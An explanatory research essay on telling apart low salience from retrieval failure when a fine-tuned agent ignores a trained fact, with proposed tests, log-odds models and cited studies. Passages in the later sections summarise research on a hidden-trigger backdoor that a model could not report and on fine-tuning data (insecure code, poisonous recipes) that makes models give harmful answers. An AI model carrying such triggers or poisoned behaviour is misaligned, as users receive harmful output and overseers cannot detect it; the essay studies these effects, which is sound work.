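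To find out why the agent failed, the researchers repeated these tasks with the original conversation in the prompt. This corrected 31 percent of the failures, which they attribute to the memory search. Stating the preference plainly in the prompt corrected another 53 percent, where the agent had apparently not understood what the conversation implied. Neither change corrected the other 16 percent. When users had originally stated their preferences outright, the memory search accounted for nearly half of the failures. It found the allergy when the user asked about allergies, but not when the user asked about a picnic.

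Mem0 searches a separate store, so a model's own weights may behave differently, but the result is still a reason not to treat recall in reply to a question as recall during a task. For Orrin, the overestimate does no harm if it is proportionally the same for both wordings, because the 0.63 accounts for it. If the question helps recall more for the paraphrase than for the training wording, the calculation will underestimate how much the paraphrase reduced retrieval.

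The formula also assumes that the agent can't appear to use a fact without retrieving it. Feng and colleagues give figures for a simpler memory system that searches for shared words. When users had only hinted at their preferences, the agent acted on 20 percent of those it could recall. Their other figures imply that it also seemed to act on about 18 percent of those it could not recall, so most of its apparent use of memory was coincidence. For the same reason, the 60 and 20 percent should include only runs beyond the number that the copy trained on "ninety days" would produce.

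### Tests that separate the explanations

An experimenter who can rerun the agent with other prompts has several ways to find out whether the paraphrase lowered the fact's salience or kept the agent from retrieving it. The table gives the result that each explanation predicts:

| Test | If the paraphrase lowered salience | If it blocked retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question in the paraphrase's words | Recall nearly as good as with the training wording | Recall much worse |
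| Multiple choice | High score | High or low score |
| Probability of "nine" compared with a random number | Clearly higher | No higher |
| More thinking before acting | Use recovers | Use recovers only if the agent finds a better cue itself |
| Fact stated in the ticket | Gap between wordings closes | Gap between wordings closes |
| No cue, or no training on Orrin | Little or no use | Little or no use |

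The direct question is the most informative of these. "How long does Orrin's storage for old files keep them?" repeats the ticket's phrase and avoids "archive", "deletes" and "records", because using any of those words would test a different cue from the one in the ticket. The question also has to run in the direction the model was trained on, from the archive to the nine days.

A high score on a multiple-choice question is weak evidence that a model can retrieve a fact, because the options can serve as cues. The format also resembles an exam, which some models treat as a special situation, as in Donnelly and colleagues' experiment. A low score on a reworded question suggests that the model can't retrieve the fact from that wording, provided it does well on the same options when the question uses the training wording.

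The probability of the right answer can reveal a link too weak to ever produce a correct reply. Comparing numbers needs care, because "thirty days" is a common period for keeping files and may be more probable than "nine days" for any archive. The experimenter can correct for this by subtracting each answer's log-probability before fine-tuning from its log-probability afterwards. If "nine" has gained much more than the random number when the question uses the training wording, but no more when it uses the paraphrase, the paraphrase doesn't lead the model to retrieve the fact.

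More thinking gives the agent time to notice the archive, but it also lets the agent supply its own cues. Suppose its notes read "Orrin's storage is the Orrin archive, which deletes its records after nine days". The agent restated the paraphrase in the training wording before producing the number, so we can't tell from the notes whether the paraphrase alone could have retrieved the number.

Stating the fact in the ticket shows how often the agent would use it if retrieval never failed. That rate can be well below 100 percent. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to 287 Korean multiple-choice questions with and without the necessary facts in the prompt. On questions about whether a single rule applied, supplying the facts brought seven of eight models to between 83 and 100 percent. When several rules competed, scores with the facts supplied ranged from 63 to 94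 percent. Adding statements about how the rules related to one another raised those scores by 3 to 15 points, so much of the remaining difficulty was in applying the facts.

The experimenter should measure the ceiling separately for each wording. Suppose every ticket now includes the sentence "The Orrin archive deletes its records after nine days". If the agent uses this fact in 75 percent of runs with the original cue but only 40 percent with "Orrin's storage for old files", retrieval from training can't explain the difference. The agent may have failed to link the old files to the records in the sentence.

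The last row of the table checks whether the agent would have done the same thing without the training. For knowledge from pretraining, this check is often impossible. *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (2026), which tests whether models can reproduce 77 known algorithms, assumes that every model met all of them in training. The paper acknowledges that it can't verify this, and that without the training data it can't distinguish a failure to retrieve an algorithm from never having learned it. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because the experimenter wrote the documents and can train a second copy of the model without them.

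### When a recognised cue has no influence

An agent might answer the direct question correctly in both wordings, think of the nine days during the task, and still give them little weight. Experiments that put all the relevant information in the prompt help distinguish this from low salience, because the model has nothing to retrieve from training.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, built a benchmark of this kind with 500 invented scenarios. In one test, two sources make contradictory reports. Later checks have confirmed seven of eight earlier reports from one source and four of eight from the other. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which report it would go with. They then exchanged the two records and measured how far the model's choices shifted. These are the results for five of the 13 models on the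 main set of scenarios:

| Model | Identified the better source | Shift in choices after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |

All five models could identify the cue almost perfectly, but its effect on their decisions ranged from none to a complete reversal. The models with small shifts weren't necessarily wrong, since the scenarios have no single correct answer until a trusted record settles the matter. Still, the results show that we can't predict how much a cue will influence a model's decision by asking the model about it directly.

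The researchers then tried to increase the influence in three Qwen models. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts after the scenario raised the shift from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Arranging the same facts as a structured record made no further difference. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the shift to 64.4 points. Qwen3.6-27B followed a similar pattern, but the shift stayed below one point throughout in the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

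The restatement made the facts more prominent, while the rule specified what to do with them. The rule had the greater effect in both of the larger models. If the Orrin agent answers direct questions well and still ignores the nine days, low salience may be only part of the reason. One remedy would be to instruct the agent to finish every backup before the storage provider deletes the originals. This would help the agent apply the fact, but mentioning deletion would also make the fact easier to retrieve. An experimenter who tried only this instruction couldn't tell which effect had helped.

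### Crossing wording with prominence

A better way to isolate salience is to vary the cue's prominence separately from its wording. In one pair of tickets, the cue appears on line 60 of a configuration file, once in the training wording and once in the paraphrase. In another pair, the same two phrases appear in the title. If the paraphrase only makes the cue easy to overlook, moving the cue to the title should remove most of the paraphrase's disadvantage. If the agent can't retrieve the nine days from the paraphrase at all, the move should improve results only for the training wording.

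The experimenter should compare the gaps in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because the same change in a cue's effect produces different changes in percentage points at different starting rates. The first row below repeats the original result, and the others are possible results with the cue in the title:

| Position of the cue | Training wording | Paraphrase | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
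| Line 60 | 60% | 20% | 40 | 1.79 |
| Title, result A | 90% | 85% | 5 | 0.46 |
| Title, result B | 90% | 60% | 30 | 1.79 |
| Title, result C | 90% | 30% | 60 | 3.04 |

Result A favours salience, since the paraphrase works almost as well as the training wording once the agent can't miss it. Result C favours a retrieval failure. In Result B, the odds of using the fact are still six times as high with the training wording, exactly as they were on line 60, so prominence has raised the odds by the same factor for both wordings. The gap shrinks from 40 to 30 points, which is easy to misread as prominence partly making up for the paraphrase.

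Even result A could be misleading if 90 percent is the agent's ceiling, meaning that it uses the nine days in only 90 percent of runs when the ticket states them. The training wording would then have no room to improve, while the paraphrase could still catch up, so the gap would shrink whatever its cause. A less prominent position, such as the middle of the ticket's first paragraph, might leave both wordings below the ceiling.

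Layout changes can also affect a model's choices without making the cue more prominent. As a control, Zhang, Jiang and Lu added irrelevant structured text to their scenarios, matching the length of the useful additions. This alone reduced the effect of report order on Qwen3.5-27B from 41.8 to 16.0 points. The Orrin experiment needs a similar control, such as a ticket whose title names the project's office instead of the archive. The title that repeats the cue must add nothing to it. "Backups for Orrin's storage for old files" is acceptable, but "Orrin's storage: check how long it keeps old files" adds a direct question.

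### Failures with nothing to distract from the cue

Low salience can't explain every failure. In the reversal curse, models trained on a fact in only one order usually fail questions that require the other order. In Berglund and colleagues' tests, the right name was no more probable than a random one. Yet a question like "Which archive deletes its records after nine days?" contains no other task, and the cue makes up nearly the whole prompt, so it is hard to miss. Fact salience doesn't explain the failure either, because it concerns whether a fact comes up unasked, and here the user asks for it.

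This is a counterexample to the argument about the two tickets. A reversed question is about the same fact and uses most of the same words, so by the same reasoning, reversing it would only make the fact less salient. But even if more salient names crowded out the right one, the right name should still be more probable than a name chosen at random, unless the prompt gave it no support.

The counterexample has limited reach because "Orrin's storage for old files" keeps the direction of the training sentence, and models handle new wording much better than a new direction. Jang, Kim and Lee's list entries are a closer match. The model failed on them with no change of direction and nothing else in the prompt, though it was very small and had seen only one sentence form. Given these cases, the Orrin agent could also fail at retrieval, especially if its training documents varied little.

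### A shift in behaviour that needs no cue

Under both explanations, the cue helps bring out the fact. But fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in general, so the agent might choose short intervals for every archive without recalling anything about Orrin.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found evidence for such a general change. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on several tasks from earlier research. In one, the model learned to choose the risky option in many scenarios, with no label telling it which option was risky, and could later describe itself as a risk-taker. The researchers trained a small add-on to a single layer and examined the list of numbers it added to the model's internal state at each token. If h is the original state, the simplest possibility is

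h′ = h + v

where v is a constant, called a steering vector. They compared the additions at 20 tokens of a training example with those at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet before Trafalgar. Nearly all the additions lay along a single line. When the researchers trained a constant vector directly, without the add-on, it produced the same generalisation at least as well on all the tasks except one involving a hidden trigger.

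In the trigger task, the model had to choose risky options only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. The researchers added the same vector to the last token of every prompt, but the model still behaved differently with and without the phrase. The rest of the network evidently responded to the combination of the phrase and the vector. However, both methods did poorly when the researchers asked the model whether it had such a trigger.

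None of these tasks taught a plainly stated fact like the nine-day limit. In the closest one, the model learned distances from an unnamed "City 12345" and had to work out which real city it was. The researchers added the trained vector only at the code name, so the model still needed that name as a cue. Additions along one line can also differ in size and even in sign. The add-on could have made a large change at some tokens and a tiny one at others, which would again make the effect depend on the prompt.

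There is also some evidence of a general shift after synthetic document fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that models fine-tuned on one subject carry a bias towards it even in unrelated text. When the researchers removed this bias from three small models, all three got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in one ordinary web text for every ten synthetic documents reduced the bias considerably. Slocum and colleagues used both web pages and markers, but their models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

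Mixed training data can also make a learned behaviour depend heavily on cues. Training on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Dubiński and colleagues mixed examples of such code with ordinary conversations. GPT-4o then gave harmful answers to ordinary prompts less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the data. But when prompts asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code in the training data, a model trained on only 20 percent insecure code gave harmful answers 22 percent of the time. In another experiment, they trained a model on poisonous fish recipes mixed with harmless recipes. It gave harmful replies to 8.7 percent of messages about being bored on a fishing trip and to none about being bored on a road trip.

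Bakman and colleagues describe a simple way for both kinds of effect to arise. If a layer multiplies the state h by a table of weights W, and fine-tuning changes the table by ΔW, the output changes by h·ΔW. Now split h into a part m that all prompts have in common and a part c that depends on the cue:

h·ΔW = m·ΔW + c·ΔW

The first term is a constant shift, and the second varies with the cue. Prompts that the model represents similarly will also shift similarly. Bakman and colleagues found this in their fine-tuned models, where test questions shifted in close to the same way as training questions, and unrelated questions shifted in less similar directions. Real networks aren't linear, so the equation is only a guide, but it shows that a constant shift and an effect of the cue can coexist.

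A constant shift can't explain the gap between the two tickets, because it would affect both equally. It can hide how large the gap is. Suppose that the fine-tuned agent chooses an interval under nine days in 15 percent of runs for any archive, simply because it has read so much about lost files. If b is this base rate and u the observed rate, the cue's own contribution is

(u − b) / (1 − b)

which gives 53 percent for the training wording and 6 percent for the paraphrase. The paraphrase has then reduced the effect of the cue by a factor of nine, when the raw figures suggested a factor of three. Direct recall of 30 percent from the paraphrase would no longer explain the whole fall either, since it predicts a contribution of 17 percent.

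The experimenter can measure the base rate with tickets that name Halden, the archive absent from the training documents. If the agent trained on "nine days" chooses shorter intervals for Halden than an untrained agent does, some of the change does not depend on a mention of Orrin. Comparing this agent with the copy trained on "ninety days" helps distinguish general caution about lost files, which should appear in both copies, from a preference for short periods, which should appear only in the "nine days" copy.

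### Are salience and retrieval the same quantity?

One objection to this analysis is that a neural network doesn't divide facts into retrievable and irretrievable ones. A cue makes the model more or less likely to state a fact, and a direct question makes it more likely still. On this view, an irretrievable fact is just one with very low salience, so it is pointless to ask whether rewording changes salience or retrieval.

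The objection has some force, because a single quantity can produce much of the pattern that seems to require two. Suppose again that the log-odds of the fact coming up are a sum, this time of the strength of the link between the cue and the fact and a contribution from the rest of the prompt. If the agent always applies the fact once it comes up, the rates in the ticket of 60 percent with the training wording and 20 percent with the paraphrase correspond to log-odds of 0.41 and −1.39. Direct recall of 95 percent with the training wording corresponds to 2.94, so the direct question adds 2.54 to the log-odds compared with the ticket. Adding the same amount for the paraphrase gives 1.15, or direct recall of 76 percent.

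If the experimenter did find 76 percent, the two models would disagree. The product formula predicts use of 48 percent, so something other than retrieval would have to account for the further fall to 20 percent. The single-quantity model accounts for the whole fall. An experimenter who relied on the product alone would wrongly conclude that the paraphrase had reduced use in two separate ways.

The single-quantity model predicts that the gap between the wordings will stay at 1.79 in log-odds however prominent the cue is, which is result B in the title experiment. Result A or C would count against the model. So would direct recall of 90 percent from the paraphrase, because the paraphrase would then lower the log-odds of recall by 0.75 in the question and 1.79 in the ticket. With 200 facts, the standard error of a recall rate near 76 percent is about three points, so a single experiment could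 distinguish 76 from 90 percent.

Measurements near 100 percent are less useful here because two models that both answer 99 percent of direct questions correctly could have links of very different strength. This might explain some of the contrast between identifying a cue and being influenced by it. A harder question can expose such differences. Qwen3.5-27B could nearly always name the source with the better record, but it could state both sources' exact scores only 54.5 percent of the time. For Orrin, the experimenter could measure the probability of "nine" instead of the percentage of correct answers, because that probability still varies when every answer is right.

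Even if there is only one scale, it has a meaningful zero, where the cue makes "nine" no more probable in the copy trained on "nine days" than in the copy trained on "ninety". At zero, a more prominent position or a direct question can make the agent more likely to name some period, but gives it no reason to prefer the right one. Above zero, the same changes can lead the agent to state the fact. An experimenter who uses a single scale still has to find out whether the paraphrase weakened the link between Orrin and the nine days or removed it, because a clearer ticket would help only if the link was weakened.
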